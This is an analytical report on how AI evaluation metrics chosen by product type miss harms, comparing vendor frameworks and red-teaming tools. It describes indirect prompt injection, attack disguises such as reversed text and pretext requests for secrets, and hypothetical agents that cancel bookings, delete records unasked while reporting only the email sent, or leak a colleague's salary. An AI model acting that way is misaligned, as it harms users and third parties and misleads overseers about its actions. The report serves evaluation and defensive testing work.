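# Harms left unmeasured when AI tests are chosen by product type

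## Product types, metrics and harms

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. Companies build applications around these models and test each application before release, and often afterwards. Developers usually start from the type of product they have and use the tests that go with it. Three types recur in the advice that makers of testing software publish. *LLM Use Cases*, a guide from one of these companies, Confident AI, gives an everyday example of each.

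A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system fetches documents relevant to a question and has a language model answer from them. Doctors might use one to look up treatment guidelines. A chatbot is a product used mainly for conversation over many turns, such as a shop's support assistant that helps customers find and buy products. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, for example to send email, run code or edit records. A travel planner that draws up an itinerary and then books the rooms is an agent.

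These types describe how a product works but not whom it can hurt. The doctors' system could quote one patient's record in an answer about another, and the travel planner could cancel a booking that its user wanted to keep. The developer will learn of such failures before users do only if one of the chosen tests can detect them.

### How a test works

A test case is a defined input with some standard of success. The developer runs the system on it and records the run. A metric is a rule that turns that record into a score, often with a pass threshold. A test suite is the set of test cases and metrics that a team uses on one product.

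Suppose a test case asks the doctors' system for the highest safe dose of a drug in kidney disease. The system retrieves three passages from the guidelines and writes an answer. The team wants to measure the answer's faithfulness, also called groundedness, which is the degree to which the retrieved documents support its claims. Ordinary code is bad at this because the same claim can be worded in many ways, so the team uses an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Ip's *LLM Evaluation Metrics* describes a method in which the judge extracts each claim from the answer and marks, yes or no, whether it agrees with the reference text. If nine out of ten claims pass, the score is 0.9, and the test case passes a threshold of 0.8 even if the failed claim is the dose.

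Judges also make mistakes. Ip, a co-founder of Confident AI, recommends them over older statistical scoring but concedes that their scores are often inconsistent. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) advises companies to have a subject expert audit the judge regularly and read the system's logs directly.

An agent leaves a longer record than a question-answering system does. This record, called a trajectory, lists the agent's steps in order, including its tool calls. A common measure of the whole trajectory is task completion, or whether the agent achieved what it was asked to do. Because models behave differently from one run to the next, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends running each test case several times. The guide gives the example of an agent with a 75% success rate, which will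 succeed in all of three trials only about 42% of the time. Even several trials can miss rare harms. A destructive action that occurs in one run in a hundred has about a 5% chance of appearing in five trials, even when the metric for it is perfect.

### Quality metrics, safety metrics and red teaming

Most metrics in everyday use are quality metrics, which measure how well a product does the job its owner intended. *AI Evals*, a practitioners' guide, defines evaluation as "the systematic measurement of quality". The job the owner intended can differ from what is in the user's interest. For example, one metric that Confident AI suggests for the shop assistant measures how well it guides customers toward a decision to buy. An assistant that misdescribed the returns policy to close a sale could score well on this metric.

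A safety metric measures the harm itself. The most familiar kind, the content-safety metric, measures hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content in a system's text. Ip lists bias and toxicity under a separate heading, "responsible metrics", rather than with the metrics for relevance, correctness and tool use.

Quality tests and safety tests overlap. Faithfulness is a quality metric, but it can detect one harm, false information, when the retrieved documents don't support the false claim. A team that follows OpenAI's advice to business leaders would write down what to avoid at each step of a workflow and add test cases for rare situations where mistakes have serious consequences. Some of these cases would effectively be safety tests, even if the team didn't call them that.

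Red teaming is testing a system by trying to make it cause harm. Red teamers look for new cases beyond those already written for a test suite. A high quality score on friendly test cases is no evidence of how the system will handle hostile ones. Anthropic, for example, has one model play the user and stress-test another through long adversarial conversations. A team can combine red teaming with its ordinary metrics by running them on the transcripts afterwards.

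### Why metrics follow the product type

Sorting metrics by product type makes engineering sense because each type has parts that a developer can test separately. Ragas' *Overview of Metrics*, the documentation of a testing library, distinguishes end-to-end metrics, which score only the application's final output, from component-level metrics, which score one part. If a RAG system answers badly, the end-to-end score shows only that something is wrong. A separate score for the retriever, the part that searches for documents, helps the developer locate the fault. Ragas gives a retriever with 50% accuracy as an example of an obvious thing to repair, but adds that a better component does not guarantee a better product. An agent's tool calls can also be tested separately, since a few lines of code can check that the agent called the right tool with the right values.

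Ip turns this into a rule for choosing metrics. A team writes its own metrics for the use case and chooses generic ones, such as faithfulness for RAG systems and task completion for agents, based on how the system is built. A developer who rebuilds the product on a different design should therefore replace the generic metrics and keep the custom ones. Anthropic also sorts its advice by type, covering four types of agent (coding, research, computer use and conversational), and tells teams they don't need to invent their tests from scratch.

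This is convenient, and it gives a good deal of influence to the recommended set, the metrics that a framework's documentation advises for a product type. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, complain that testing tools push teams toward generic, off-the-shelf metrics before anyone has looked at the product's data. They teach a course on the subject and sell a different approach, but they also report having helped more than 50 companies. The usual advice is also to use few metrics. Ip recommends no more than five. Ragas's advice is to prefer one strong signal, such as whether a user of a conversational product reached their goal, to several weak ones like coherence or helpfulness. A short list is sensible for debugging, but on a list of five, every safety metric takes the place of a quality metric unless the team keeps a separate suite for safety.

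### Eight harms

Identifying the harms that a recommended set leaves out requires a list of harms that does not depend on product type. The eight harms below are broad enough to apply to all three product types. The examples are hypothetical.

| Harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm material in the system's text | A support chatbot answers an angry customer with a slur |
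| False information | Untrue statements that a reader may act on | The doctors' system gives the wrong dose |
| Disclosure of private data | Personal or confidential information reaches someone with no right to it | An answer about one patient quotes another's record |
| Unauthorised or destructive action | An action that nobody approved, or that destroys something of value | A travel planner cancels a booking to make room for a cheaper one |
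| Discriminatory treatment | Worse service or worse decisions for people because of a group they belong to | A triage chatbot rates the same symptoms as less urgent in women |
| Damage to a user over a long conversation | Harm that builds up across many turns, such as dependence or a strengthened delusion | A chatbot agrees for weeks with a user's growing belief that the neighbours are spying |
| Obedience to injected instructions | The system follows commands hidden in something it reads | An email tells an agent to forward the whole inbox, and the agent does so |
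| Harm to people who are not users | Someone outside the exchange bears the cost | An assistant moves a volunteer to a shift she cannot work |

The categories overlap. Obedience to injected instructions, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, is more a cause of harm than a harm itself. The forwarded inbox, for example, is also a disclosure of private data and an unauthorised action. Prompt injection has its own row because a test for it needs a document, email or web page in which somebody has planted an instruction, and other tests don't include one. Harm to people who are not users also overlaps with the other rows, but it is listed separately because the injured person never appears in the conversation and so cannot complain in it.

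### Three ways a harm goes unmeasured

A measurement gap is a harm that a type of system can cause but that the metrics recommended for that type would not measure. A gap can arise in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

Sometimes no ready-made metric for the harm exists for that type of product. A developer who wanted to score how an assistant's rescheduling affects the volunteers would then have to define the harm, write the scoring rule and check it against human judgement. Few small teams will do that for a harm that no customer has yet reported.

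In other cases the metric exists but the recommended set omits it. Ip counts bias and toxicity metrics among the ones a team will likely need before launch. His company's guide to use cases suggests neither for its RAG system, chatbot or agent, though it warns that its suggestions are only a starting point. A developer can easily fix this by adding the metric, but must first know that something is missing.

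A metric can return a good score without ever receiving the data in which the harm appears, and this failure is the hardest to notice. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends its run by saying it has booked a flight, but the airline's database contains no reservation. A metric that reads only the closing message will pass the run, so catching the failure requires checking the database. Similarly, a content-safety metric that scores only the agent's last message will miss harmful content in an email the agent wrote five steps earlier. Ragas separates single-turn metrics, which score one exchange, from multi-turn metrics, which score several. Scoring single exchanges may miss a harm that builds up over two hundred of them, since each may look harmless on its own.

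The test cases can also prevent a harm from appearing in the data. If no document in the test collection contains a planted instruction, the runs can't show whether the system would obey one, even if the metric covers the full trajectory. Adding metrics doesn't help when the data lacks the harm, so the developer has to record more of the run or write different cases.

If the metrics recommended for a product type omit a harm, a developer who uses only those metrics will have no score for it. A given company may still have tested for the harm through a red team or a safety suite under another name, and the developer of the underlying model will have run tests as well.

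### Products of mixed type

Choosing tests by product type is harder to defend because some products fit more than one type. Confident AI lists a banking assistant as an example of a chatbot, even though the assistant makes transactions. Anthropic distinguishes its "conversational agents" from traditional chatbots because they use tools and take actions during a conversation.

In 2025, OpenAI deliberately combined product types. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes a single system that can operate websites like one earlier product, synthesise information like another, and converse like ChatGPT. OpenAI also offers businesses Presence, whose agents answer questions, use company systems and take approved actions. But Presence starts from a specific job, such as resolving billing disputes, and gives the agent only the knowledge and access that job requires, so a tester has less to consider.

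The personal agents of 2026 have no such boundary. Meta launched its assistant, Muse, a few weeks before OpenAI announced a rival called Dots on 29 September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and keeps one conversation with its user across ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. According to *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), both Muse and Dots can access a user's emails, logins and calendar. Dots can also send email and make purchases. These agents are no longer tools for specialists. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

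One of OpenAI's demonstrations covers all three product types in about a minute. A Dot works out that its user is still busy at dinner time, checks the calendar and suggests two meals with prices. After the user picks one, it prepares the order and waits for approval. By then it has read private data, held a conversation and used a shop. The tests recommended for any one product type would cover only part of that.

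OpenAI has put controls on a Dot's actions. Background research that a Dot starts unprompted uses read-only tools, users can require approval for chosen actions or block them, and users must always change passwords themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Controls like these may prevent a good deal of harm, but somebody still has to test how often they fail. OpenAI's public measure of the work itself is *LifeVal*, a useful quality benchmark that scores how well AI helps people complete everyday tasks, from finding childcare to government paperwork.

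OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday use in which a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organiser rearrange the shifts. A developer who classed this product as an agent and measured task completion would learn whether the conflict was resolved. The volunteers are not users, and the score would reflect how the new shifts affected them only if someone had written that into the test case.

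## What framework documentation tells developers to measure

Developers who have chosen a product type can look up what to measure in a testing framework's documentation. The documentation is public and specific, so anyone can check which harms its advice covers. Some teams add safety metrics that no guide mentions and others skip ones that every guide recommends, but the documentation doesn't show how many do either. Vendors also change these pages without notice, so any description of them soon goes out of date.

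Framework vendors offer many more metrics than they recommend. Below, a metric is "recommended" if the vendor suggests it for a product type or for all applications, and "available" if the vendor lists it in the catalogue without suggesting it.

### Starting suggestions without safety metrics

DeepEval, Confident AI's open-source testing library, offers more than 50 ready-made metrics, but its *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics* advises teams to use at most five. Ip gives the same limit, but DeepEval also divides it into two or three generic metrics that fit the type of system and one or two custom metrics that fit the use case. The purpose is to make teams decide what they care about most.

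DeepEval then suggests starting metrics for each product type. For an agent, it suggests starting with Task Completion. Developers can add Step Efficiency, Plan Adherence and Plan Quality if the route to the result matters, and can use Tool Correctness and Argument Correctness, which evaluate single tool calls, to help diagnose problems. For a chatbot, it suggests only Conversation Completeness, which measures whether the conversation met the user's needs. For a RAG system, it suggests Answer Relevancy and Faithfulness. Apart from Faithfulness, which can detect false information, these metrics measure only how well the product works.

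DeepEval has a separate family of safety metrics: Bias, Toxicity, Non-Advice, Misuse, PIILeakage (PII is personally identifiable information, such as a name with an account number) and Role Violation. A developer can add one with a few lines of code. But DeepEval's advice on choosing metrics omits this family and covers only custom metrics and generic ones for agents, conversations, voice and RAG.

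The limit of five metrics makes this omission more serious, since a team with three type-specific metrics and two custom ones cannot add another. It could use one of the custom metrics to measure a harm, though DeepEval's own example of a custom metric for a medical chatbot is helpfulness.

Ragas' *List of available metrics* is a smaller catalogue that similarly groups metrics by application. The RAG group has faithfulness, response relevancy and several measures of retrieval. For agents, version 0.3.0 lists topic adherence, tool call accuracy and goal accuracy. None of these measures a harm other than false information. Ragas also has general-purpose metrics such as Aspect Critic, which scores a response against a criterion the developer writes. A developer can use Aspect Critic to measure private data leaks, but has to define what counts as a leak.

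Google publishes advice in several places, and the pages don't agree with each other. Google's *Evaluation Guide* accompanies a command-line tool for building agents. Its June 2026 version had a quick reference for choosing metrics by type:

- Agents with custom tools get a check on the sequence of tool calls and a score for the quality of the final response.
- Agents that use Google Search, or other tools inside the model, get only the response score, because those tool calls don't appear in the recorded trajectory.
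- RAG agents get the response score and a check for hallucinations, meaning claims that the available information does not support.

Google's tutorial *Evaluating Agents with ADK* includes no safety metric. Readers use the Agent Development Kit (ADK), Google's toolkit for developers, to build tests for a customer-service agent. The test file sets two pass marks, one for how well the tool calls match the expected ones and one for how closely the response matches a reference answer.

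A November 2026 version of *Evaluation Criteria*, a page in ADK's own reference documentation, includes a safety criterion that checks an agent's response for harmful content, and describes it as "essential for user-facing applications". A customer-service agent is user-facing, so a developer who copied the tutorial's file would leave out a check that Google considers essential. ADK reports four measures of efficiency for every test, including the number of tool calls and the time taken, and developers can't turn them off, but the safety criterion runs only if the developer adds it and has a Google Cloud project.

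Google may also be moving away from choosing metrics by product type. Another set of instructions for the command-line tool, which a third-party site has reposted as *google agents cli eval*, matches metrics to goals, including compliance with safety policy. A developer who reads the list will at least see safety there, whatever the product is.

### Recommended sets that include harm

Some RAG test suites do measure harm. *Assess performance*, from the data and AI platform company Databricks, recommends four metrics for a RAG application's responses: correctness, relevance, groundedness and safety. The safety metric uses an LLM judge to look for harmful content. Databricks' *Built-in LLM judges* also includes a safety judge in its general list for agents.

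Databricks, however, describes safety narrowly, as the absence of toxicity. Suppose a doctor asks the doctors' system about a treatment, and the answer quotes another patient's record to illustrate it. That answer could pass all four response metrics, since it could be correct, relevant, fully grounded in a retrieved document and free of toxic language.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) also offers harm metrics for RAG. *Use metrics to understand RAG system performance* lists ten built-in metrics for systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. Harmfulness covers hate, insults, violence and sexual content, Stereotyping covers generalisations about individuals or groups, and Refusal measures how evasive the answers are. AWS leaves the choice of metrics to the developer and does not recommend these in particular. However, a developer choosing Faithfulness will see Harmfulness in the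 same list, which does not happen with DeepEval's starting suggestions.

Developers can also have AWS test the retriever alone, but only on whether the retrieved texts are relevant and whether they cover the necessary information. A retriever that fetched a confidential file on the right subject would score well on both metrics.

AWS has a separate service for evaluating agents, AgentCore Evaluations. According to AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator*, its built-in evaluators include harmfulness and stereotyping, as well as how often the agent achieves users' goals and how accurate its tool parameters are. The service also offers DeepEval's PIILeakage metric for developers concerned about privacy. AWS's *Third-party evaluators* explains that the console keeps DeepEval's metrics in their own section, which is collapsed by default and also includes an evaluator for whether a response is funny. AWS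 makes no claims about the quality of DeepEval's metrics.

AWS has also made it easier to test for harms that a team has already thought of. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026) describes tests in which developers state how a session should go, or which tools the agent should call and in what order. The travel planner's developers could use such a test to check that the agent never cancels an existing booking.

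Google Cloud's platform for agents comes closer to a recommendation. Its *Manage evaluation metrics* lists four metrics for a single exchange with an agent (final response quality, tool use quality, hallucination and safety), and the sample code runs all four. According to its *Details for managed rubric-based metrics*, the policies behind the safety score cover hate speech, harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, and personal and demographic data. This is the only general safety metric in these catalogues that explicitly includes private data, but it scores only the prompt and the response, so it would miss personal data that an agent leaked in an email.

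Google's *Agent and model evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA* also presents safety as a normal part of testing an agent, listing it with task success and tool use among the things developers usually want to know. This announcement differs from the quick reference, so a developer's first test suite may depend a lot on which page of Google's documentation they open.

### Microsoft's restrictions by type of target

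Microsoft gives the clearest advice on harm. It recommends combinations of metrics, which it calls evaluators, to developers who use Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. For RAG, it recommends Retrieval, Groundedness, Relevance and Content Safety. For agents, it recommends Tool Call Accuracy, Task Adherence, Intent Resolution and Content Safety. It also tells developers of all applications to add evaluators for four kinds of harmful content: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence and self-harm.

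The agent set also covers some unauthorised actions. Task Adherence measures whether an agent does its task according to its instructions. Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, which describes the company's automated attack tool, says this includes respecting rules and avoiding unauthorised actions. An agent that broke a written rule against cancelling bookings should fail, but the evaluator would have much less basis for judging the cancellation if nobody had written the rule.

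Microsoft's catalogue includes six more risk and safety evaluators that are not in the recommended combinations. Three match harms in the list of eight. Indirect Attack measures whether a response followed an instruction planted in a document. Prohibited Actions measures whether an agent did something its developer's policy forbids. Sensitive Data Leakage measures whether an agent exposed financial, medical or other personal information.

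The product type determines which risks a developer can measure with Microsoft's evaluators. The June 2026 version of Microsoft's table of risk evaluators still marked Indirect Attack "Model only", and Prohibited Actions and Sensitive Data Leakage "Agents only". The two agent evaluators were previews, which Microsoft does not recommend for production use, and they did not work on models or on datasets of recorded answers.

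The second restriction has a technical reason: Prohibited Actions and Sensitive Data Leakage both take the agent's tool calls as input, and a system without tools has none. The restriction on Indirect Attack is harder to justify. Agents read emails, documents and web pages, and an agent that follows an instruction planted in them can usually do more damage than a program that only writes text.

Under these restrictions, the evaluators available for the doctors' system depend on how its developers build it. If they build it as a fixed sequence of steps that searches the guidelines and then calls a model, they can score its answers for indirect attacks but can't use Sensitive Data Leakage. If they rebuild it as a Foundry agent that calls the search function as a tool, they can use Sensitive Data Leakage but not Indirect Attack, even though the system could reveal the same patients' records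 in both versions.

### Advice for conversations

Chatbots get less advice about harm than the other two types. Microsoft recommends no combination of metrics for them, though its advice for all applications applies. DeepEval suggests a single metric, for completeness. Google Cloud has three metrics for multi-turn conversations, covering task success, tool use and trajectory quality, but it lists its safety metric under single exchanges.

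Databricks offers judges that assess a whole conversation. They measure whether the system answered every question, remembered what the user had told it and complied with guidelines, and whether the user became frustrated. A developer could write safety rules into those guidelines. The frustration judge, UserFrustration, is a sensible measure of service, but it could make a harmful conversation look fine, because a user whose growing delusion meets with constant agreement may never become frustrated.

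The best ready-made option is in MLflow, an open-source project that Databricks started. MLflow's *Built-in LLM Judges* includes ConversationalSafety, which checks that the assistant's responses across a conversation are safe and free of harmful content. It could detect some of the harm that builds up over many turns, if the judge classifies the pattern as harmful, but it doesn't check specifically for dependence or delusion. MLflow's ordinary Safety judge is available only in the Databricks-managed version, though MLflow plans to make it open source.

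ADK offers a more precise option for developers willing to write their own rules. One of its criteria gives a judge the full conversation and a list of yes-or-no questions. In ADK's medical example, the agent must ask about age, existing conditions and medication before giving personal advice. If the user reveals a risk late in the conversation, the agent must correct what it said earlier. These are good tests of harm over a conversation, but they are examples of custom rules, so a developer has to read far enough into the reference to find them and then adapt them.

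### OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies best known for their models do not publish recommended sets of this kind in their general guides. Anthropic's guide sorts tests by structure as well as by the four types of agent. It separates tests of a single prompt and response, which were the main way to test earlier models, from tests of several turns and tests of agents. A team using the guide to design tests still has to decide what each one should measure.

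OpenAI advises businesses to use tests made for their own workflow or product, and doesn't sort this advice by product type. It admits that definitive methods for making such tests "have yet to emerge". It expects a consumer product and an internal automation to need different processes. That distinction is based on who uses the product and what for, which is more relevant to harm than whether the product is a RAG system or an agent.

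OpenAI's guides for developers are more mixed. OpenAI's *Evals* lists separate guides for plugins, customer-support agents and "agentic systems". In June 2026 it added a guide to moving from OpenAI's evaluation product to Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing and red teaming. Developers who switch will choose their metrics from Promptfoo's documentation.

### The eight harms by product type

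The table combines the advice and the catalogues. "In part" means that a metric would detect some forms of the harm. Where a framework has no separate list for chatbots, the chatbot column uses its general metrics and any of its agent metrics that don't need tools. A harm counts as not offered if no framework here has a ready-made metric for it, though most let developers write their own.

| Harm | RAG system | Chatbot | Agent |
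|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Recommended: Microsoft, Databricks, Google's ADK. Available: DeepEval, AWS | Recommended: Microsoft, Google's ADK. Available: DeepEval, AWS, MLflow | Recommended: Microsoft, Google's ADK. Available: DeepEval, AWS, Databricks |
| False information | Recommended: DeepEval, Microsoft, Databricks, Google. Available: AWS, Ragas | Available: DeepEval, AWS, Google Cloud, Databricks | Available: DeepEval, AWS, Google Cloud, Databricks |
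| Disclosure of private data | Recommended: Google's ADK. Available: DeepEval | Recommended: Google's ADK. Available: DeepEval, Microsoft, AWS |
| Unauthorised or destructive action | Not offered | Not offered | Recommended in part: Microsoft, Google. Available: Microsoft |
| Discriminatory treatment | In part (biased wording only). Recommended: Microsoft. Available: DeepEval, AWS | In part (biased wording only). Recommended: Microsoft. Available: DeepEval, AWS | In part (biased wording only). Recommended: Microsoft. Available: DeepEval, AWS |
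| Damage to a user over a long conversation | Not offered | Available in part: MLflow | Available in part: MLflow |
| Obedience to injected instructions | Available: Microsoft | Available: Microsoft | Not offered as a metric; Microsoft tests for it by red teaming |
| Harm to people who are not users | Not offered | Not offered | Not offered |

Harmful content is the only harm for which at least two frameworks recommend a metric for every product type. The frameworks cover false information well for RAG systems but much less for the other types, although chatbots and agents also make false statements. This is probably because false statements are easier to check in a RAG system, which comes with documents to compare each answer against. A chatbot answering from the model's own knowledge has no such documents.

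Some of the empty cells matter less than others. A RAG system that can only search and write can take few destructive actions, so its developers don't need a metric for them until they give it another tool. The gap is more serious for chatbots that can make transactions, such as Confident AI's banking assistant. Their developers would have to look in the agent column for a metric.

Google's entry for private data draws on two pages. ADK recommends its safety criterion for user-facing products, and the Google Cloud service that computes the score checks for personal data. A developer who read only ADK's description, which mentions hate speech, harassment and dangerous information, wouldn't know that the criterion also covers privacy. Google's entry for unauthorised actions is also indirect, because the criterion for tool calls, in its default mode, fails any run with a call the developer did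 not expect, whether or not the call is harmful.

Measuring biased wording is a poor substitute for measuring discriminatory treatment. A triage chatbot could rate women's symptoms as less urgent in respectful language. Detecting this requires comparing results from two test cases that differ only in the patient's sex, and no framework in the table offers a ready-made test of this kind for a product type.

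The table also overstates the coverage any one team would have, since it pools the advice of several frameworks and most teams will follow one. DeepEval's starting suggestions give the developer of a RAG system a score for false information but for no other harm on the list, and they give the developer of an agent or a chatbot no score for any of them. Developers who use Microsoft's combinations for RAG systems or agents will also look for harmful content and biased wording, and those building agents will catch some breaches of written rules.

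### Red teaming as the answer

A vendor could fairly reply that these suites are for measuring quality and that finding harm is the job of red teaming. The documentation partly supports this. DeepEval's documentation directs readers who want a full red-teaming framework to DeepTeam, a companion product, but it does so under its safety metrics, not in the starting suggestions for agents, chatbots or RAG. Microsoft tells customers to evaluate risk and safety themselves whichever model they use, and encourages them to run its AI Red Teaming Agent during design, during development and before release.

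Microsoft's tool automates attacks on an AI system, starting with a set of harmful requests for each category of risk. It can disguise the requests, for example by reversing the characters, because a model may answer a disguised request that it would otherwise refuse. The tool sends the requests to the system under test and scores the responses with the same risk evaluators that developers can run themselves. It then calculates the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that worked.

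The tool covers much of what the recommended set leaves out for agents. Microsoft (2025) describes its test for indirect prompt injection. The test pairs a harmless user request with an email or document that has a space for an attack, fills the space with an instruction, and feeds the result to the agent through a mock tool. It then checks whether the agent obeyed, for example by leaking personal data or taking a prohibited action. Foundry's metric for indirect attacks is marked "Model only", but this test covers the same weakness in agents.

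The test for data leakage works in a similar way. The tool gives the agent mock Azure services, such as a database and a password store, filled with invented secrets. It prompts the agent for the secrets directly and then under a pretext, such as needing sample account numbers for a compliance check. It then searches the agent's output for text formatted like sensitive data, whether or not the data is real. This should work well for account numbers, but it could easily miss a sentence revealing that a named patient has HIV, because such a sentence has no fixed format.

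For prohibited actions, Microsoft drafts a list based on the agent's tools and requires the developer to confirm or edit it. The list has three levels:

- Some actions, such as social scoring, are always forbidden.
- High-risk actions, such as financial transactions, need a person's approval.
- Irreversible actions, such as deleting files, need both a warning and confirmation.

Making developers think about what an agent could do wrong is much better than having them choose metrics from a catalogue. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* includes sample code that tests an agent on prohibited actions, task adherence and data leakage, with indirect injection as one of the attacks. A developer who copied that sample would test for three harms that DeepEval's suggestions for agents miss.

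Product type still limits the coverage. The tool can test both models and agents for harmful content, copyrighted text, insecure code and unfounded guesses about a person's characteristics. It tests only agents for data leakage, prohibited actions and task adherence, the same restriction as in the table of evaluators. If the developers had built the doctors' system as a fixed sequence of steps, neither red teaming nor the metrics would check it for leaks of private data.

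According to the December 2025 version of its documentation, Microsoft supported testing only for certain agents hosted on Foundry, and only for their calls to Azure tools. It did not support agents hosted elsewhere, browser automation or computer use. Those exclusions would apply to personal agents like OpenAI's Dots. The mock tools could return invented data but could not simulate the effects of an action, so a tester could not let an agent delete a mock file and then check the result.

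Microsoft described the tests for data leakage and prohibited actions as English-only and single-turn, but the sample code in its documentation specifies five turns for the same categories. The tool also includes attacks that escalate over a conversation, in which the user tries to wear down the system's defences. This is a different problem from a chatbot gradually harming a user who trusts it.

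Red teaming generally imitates attackers, and Microsoft acknowledges that its runs represent only adversarial users. That is the right approach when testing for injected instructions or stolen data, and for those risks red teaming is a good answer to the objection that quality suites miss harm. But no attacker is involved when a triage chatbot underrates women's symptoms or an assistant moves a volunteer to a shift she can't work. Microsoft's test for task adherence does include some ordinary cases, and it would catch those failures if the developer had written a rule against them. None of the red-teaming tool's risk categories covers unequal treatment in ordinary use, dependence on a chatbot, or the effects of a successfully completed task on people outside the conversation.

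## What the metric definitions can and cannot register

A missing safety metric would matter less if the ordinary quality metrics also detected harm. For example, a faithfulness score might fall when an answer leaks private data, or a task-completion score might fall when an agent deletes something it shouldn't. Whether this can happen depends on what each formula counts and what data it uses.

### Formulas and data fields

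For each metric, DeepEval publishes a formula and lists the data a developer must supply. The table covers its two starting metrics for RAG systems, its one starting metric for chatbots, and two of its agent metrics.

| Metric | Suite | Score | Data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Relevancy | RAG | Relevant statements ÷ all statements in the answer | Request, answer |
| Faithfulness | RAG | Truthful claims ÷ all claims in the answer | Request, answer, retrieved text |
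| Conversation Completeness | Chatbot | Satisfied user intentions ÷ all user intentions | Text of each message and who wrote it |
| Task Completion | Agent | A judge's rating of how well the outcome matches the task | Full trajectory |
| Tool Correctness | Agent | Correctly used tools ÷ all tools called | Request, answer, tools called, tools expected |

All five scores run from 0 to 1. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, though many of its code samples use 0.7.

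DeepEval's *Faithfulness* metric counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the retrieved text, so a claim that the documents don't mention passes. The FAQ on the same page describes a stricter rule that counts only supported claims, and Ragas' *Faithfulness* also requires support. If six of an answer's ten claims match the documents, one contradicts them and three aren't mentioned in them, the answer scores 0.9 under the looser rule and 0.6 under the stricter one.

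Answer Relevancy ignores the retrieved text altogether. DeepEval's *Answer Relevancy* warns that an answer can be on topic and still be made up.

For conversations, an LLM judge lists what the user wanted and checks whether the assistant provided each thing. DeepEval's *Conversation Completeness* recommends the result as a proxy for user satisfaction.

Task Completion also depends on a judge. As DeepEval's *Task Completion* explains, the judge infers the task and the outcome from the trajectory and rates how well they match, though a developer can specify the task instead. In its basic form, Tool Correctness uses ordinary code instead of a judge. According to DeepEval's *Tool Correctness*, the code compares the tools the agent called with those the developer expected, and by default it compares only their names.

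### One assistant and three suites

Suppose a company builds its staff an assistant that searches company files, holds conversations, sends email and edits records. Its developers could reasonably class it as a RAG system, a chatbot or an agent, and their choice would determine which of the three suites they used.

The table shows how each suite would score four hypothetical runs in which the assistant does harm, assuming the judge makes no mistakes. Any harmful run that passes therefore does so because of the metric's definition. Because the runs are hypothetical, they don't show how often real assistants behave this way.

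| Run | RAG suite | Chatbot suite | Agent suite | What the suite lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately quotes a confidential salary file | Pass: relevancy 0.75, faithfulness 1.0 | Pass: 1.0 | Pass: task 1.0, tools 1.0 | A metric for private data |
| Finishes a task and deletes records on the way | Pass: relevancy 1.0, faithfulness 1.0 | Pass: 1.0 | Pass: task 1.0, tools 0.67 | RAG and chatbot: data on tool calls. Agent: a metric for unauthorised actions |
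| Politely rejects more women than men | Pass: relevancy 1.0, faithfulness 1.0 | Pass: 1.0 | Pass: task 1.0, tools 1.0 | Data on applicants' sex, and a metric that compares groups |
| Answers nine messages well, then encourages a distressed user | Pass: relevancy 1.0, faithfulness 1.0 | Pass: 0.9 | Probably pass | A metric for harm to the user |

No suite is certain to fail any of the four runs at the default pass mark.

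### The salary file

An employee asks what a colleague, Maria Chen, earns. The assistant finds a confidential salary file and replies with her salary, her bonus, her latest raise, and the month when the company reviews pay. All four statements match the file, so faithfulness is 4/4, or 1.0. Three of them answer the question, so relevancy is 3/4, or 0.75. The employee wanted one thing and got it, so the conversation and the task are both complete. The assistant used the expected tool, file search.

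The chatbot suite would even have penalised the assistant for refusing, which was the right behaviour. The employee's only request would have gone unmet, so Conversation Completeness would have been 0/1.

DeepEval has an alternative scoring method that makes some allowance for refusals. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. For this metric, DeepEval sends Jev three questions and takes a weighted average of the answers. One question, with a quarter of the weight, asks whether the assistant ignored a request, only partly addressed it or "refused without cause". A justified refusal could get full marks on that question. But the other two ask whether the user got what they wanted, so the refusal would still score only about 0.25 and fail.

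Adding one metric is enough to catch the leak, because all three suites already record the answer that contains the salary. DeepEval's *PII Leakage* metric uses a judge to extract every statement that might contain personal information. The score is the share of those statements that contain none. The judge's rubric covers financial records and lists a sentence about someone's new salary as an example of a violation. Three of the assistant's four statements are violations, so the score is 0.25 and the run fails.

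A long answer can still pass if only a small part of it leaks private information. If Chen's salary were the only private item among ten extracted statements, the score would be 0.9. Developers can prevent this by turning on strict mode, which gives 0 to anything short of a perfect score. Using Jev as the judge also helps, because two-thirds of the weight then goes to whether the answer is free of personal information. If Jev judges with full confidence that the answer contains some, the score cannot exceed 0.33.

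However, neither setting accounts for who is asking. If Chen asked for her own salary and got the same answer, it would get the same failing score. DeepEval advises developers to evaluate such cases separately rather than lower the pass mark for everything, so someone has to decide, for each test case, who is entitled to the information.

PII Leakage also normally checks only the reply. To catch an email that disclosed Chen's salary to a friend, the developer would have to attach the metric to the step that sends email.

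### The deleted records

A manager asks the assistant to email the list of current suppliers to the purchasing team. The assistant finds the list, deletes the records of forty former suppliers to tidy the database, and sends the email. Its reply confirms the email but doesn't mention the deletion.

The RAG and chatbot suites don't use tool calls, so they would give the same scores if the assistant had deleted nothing. More metrics for the reply's text wouldn't help, since the text is accurate and harmless.

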